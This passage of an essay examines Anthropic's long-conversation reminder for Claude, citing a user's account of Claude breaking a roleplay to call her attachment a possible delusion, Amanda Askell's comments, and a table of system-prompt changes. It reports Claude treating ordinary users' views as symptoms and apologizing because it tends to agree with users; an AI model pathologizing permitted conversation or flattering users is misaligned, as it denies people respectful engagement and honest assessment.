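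In an account for Codependent AI, Mary Vale describes talking to Simon, a persona she has Claude take on, at three in the morning in September 2025, when she was in what she calls a vulnerable state. Claude broke character, described her attachment as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. Vale found this harmful, and says the same model apologized once she explained herself the next day. A defender of the reminder, however, would say it was written for just this kind of user, a vulnerable person deep in a roleplay at that hour.

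The episode can't settle the matter. Claude's apology is weak evidence because Claude tends to agree with users. Vale also misremembers at least one detail, since she identifies the model as Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released 19 days after she published her first account. But Codependent AI is right that Claude can't easily tell someone who is dissociating from someone using a private symbolic language they fully understand.

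The defense justifies a reminder that restores Claude's whole character, but the 2025 text left out the instructions to be warm. Researchers could also test the defense. If the reminder only undoes drift, Claude should judge an idea about as harshly late in a chat as it would in a new one. If Claude were noticeably harsher late in the chat, that would mean the reminder was adding coldness.

### Anthropic's response

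Anthropic may have come closest to a public answer on 5 December 2025, when it released a video of Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on Claude's character, taking questions from the public. One chapter is titled "Does the system prompt pathologize normal behavior?", which refers to the system prompt, not the reminder. TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare* (2025), a summary of the session, leaves out her answer.

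According to TeamDay's summary, Askell also thought recent models were less psychologically secure than the older Claude Opus 3. She had seen models fall into "criticism spirals" when talking to one another, almost as if they expected users to treat them badly, and she suggested that they learn this partly from what people write about AI online. If so, Claude's wariness may come more from its training than from any reminder. She also argued that people should treat models well if doing so requires little of them, even if nobody ever learns whether models can suffer. The welfare argument against the reminder relies on the same principle, so a critic and Askell could agree on it and still disagree about how much protection users would lose without the reminder.

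Anthropic's published prompts are a better record of what it changed. The company revised the paragraph on mania and psychosis for Opus 4.5 on 24 November, a few weeks after Mowshowitz's post.

| | Sonnet 4.5, October 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When Claude should act | Signs that someone "may unknowingly be experiencing" symptoms | Signs that someone "is unknowingly experiencing" symptoms |
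| How to raise concerns | "Explicitly and openly", without sugar-coating or being infantilizing | "Openly" |
| What to stay vigilant for | "Escalating detachment from reality", even after a harmless start | Any mental health issue that only becomes clear as the chat develops |
| Disagreement with Claude | Not mentioned | Reasonable disagreement is not detachment from reality |

The sentence on disagreement seems to respond to people who felt that Claude had treated their objections as symptoms, though Anthropic gave no reason for adding it. Anthropic also dropped the phrase about "seemingly harmless thinking", which had made ordinary conversation sound suspect, but widened what Claude should watch for from detachment to mental health in general.

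The tone of the prompt changed more. In October, Anthropic had asked Sonnet 4.5 for warmth in casual, emotional and advice-driven conversations. In the Opus 4.5 prompt, it dropped that restriction and told Claude to avoid "negative or condescending assumptions" about people's judgment. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic also added a passage to the Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts on 19 November stating that Claude deserves respectful engagement and need not apologize to people who insult it.

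On 18 January 2026 Anthropic reworded its explanation of the reminder but kept the same purpose. It removed the statement that Claude "may forget" its instructions and wrote instead that the reminder "exists to help Claude remember" them.

These are all changes to system prompts, and whether Anthropic also softened the reminder is unconfirmed. Codependent AI claims that Anthropic toned it down significantly under pressure from users in late 2025, and that a gentler version now appears when a chat contains certain words. It credits "public reporting" and a community of researchers on AI consciousness, but doesn't reproduce the new text. Anthropic has announced no such change. The claim is plausible, because Anthropic took the original reminder from its system prompt and later softened some of the same sentences there. The part about trigger words is harder to believe, because Anthropic ties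 the reminder to long conversations.

The reminder outlasted the controversy. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a summary of the prompt from early 2026, lists it under the heading of instruction persistence. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, elvec1o compares leaked prompts and shows that the section on Anthropic's reminders was still there in April. The published prompts can't show much more than this. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* index page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and uses unpublished versions in other chats.

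Anthropic has since changed its approach to the subjects that caused the most trouble. According to an automated summary on Willison's blog, it dropped some rules against encouraging dependency from the September 2026 prompt for Fable 5.1, such as one against inviting users to continue the conversation. That change relates more to Mowshowitz's complaint about memory than to the reminder. The prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are more relevant to the reminder. As Diffchecker shows, Anthropic tells both models to avoid claims about anyone's mental state, including the user's, because Claude can't verify what it hears. It also tells both that Claude can't diagnose anyone, and tells one not to name a condition the person hasn't disclosed. If the reminder still includes its paragraph on mania and psychosis, Claude now has to tell a user that it is worried without saying what it thinks is wrong.
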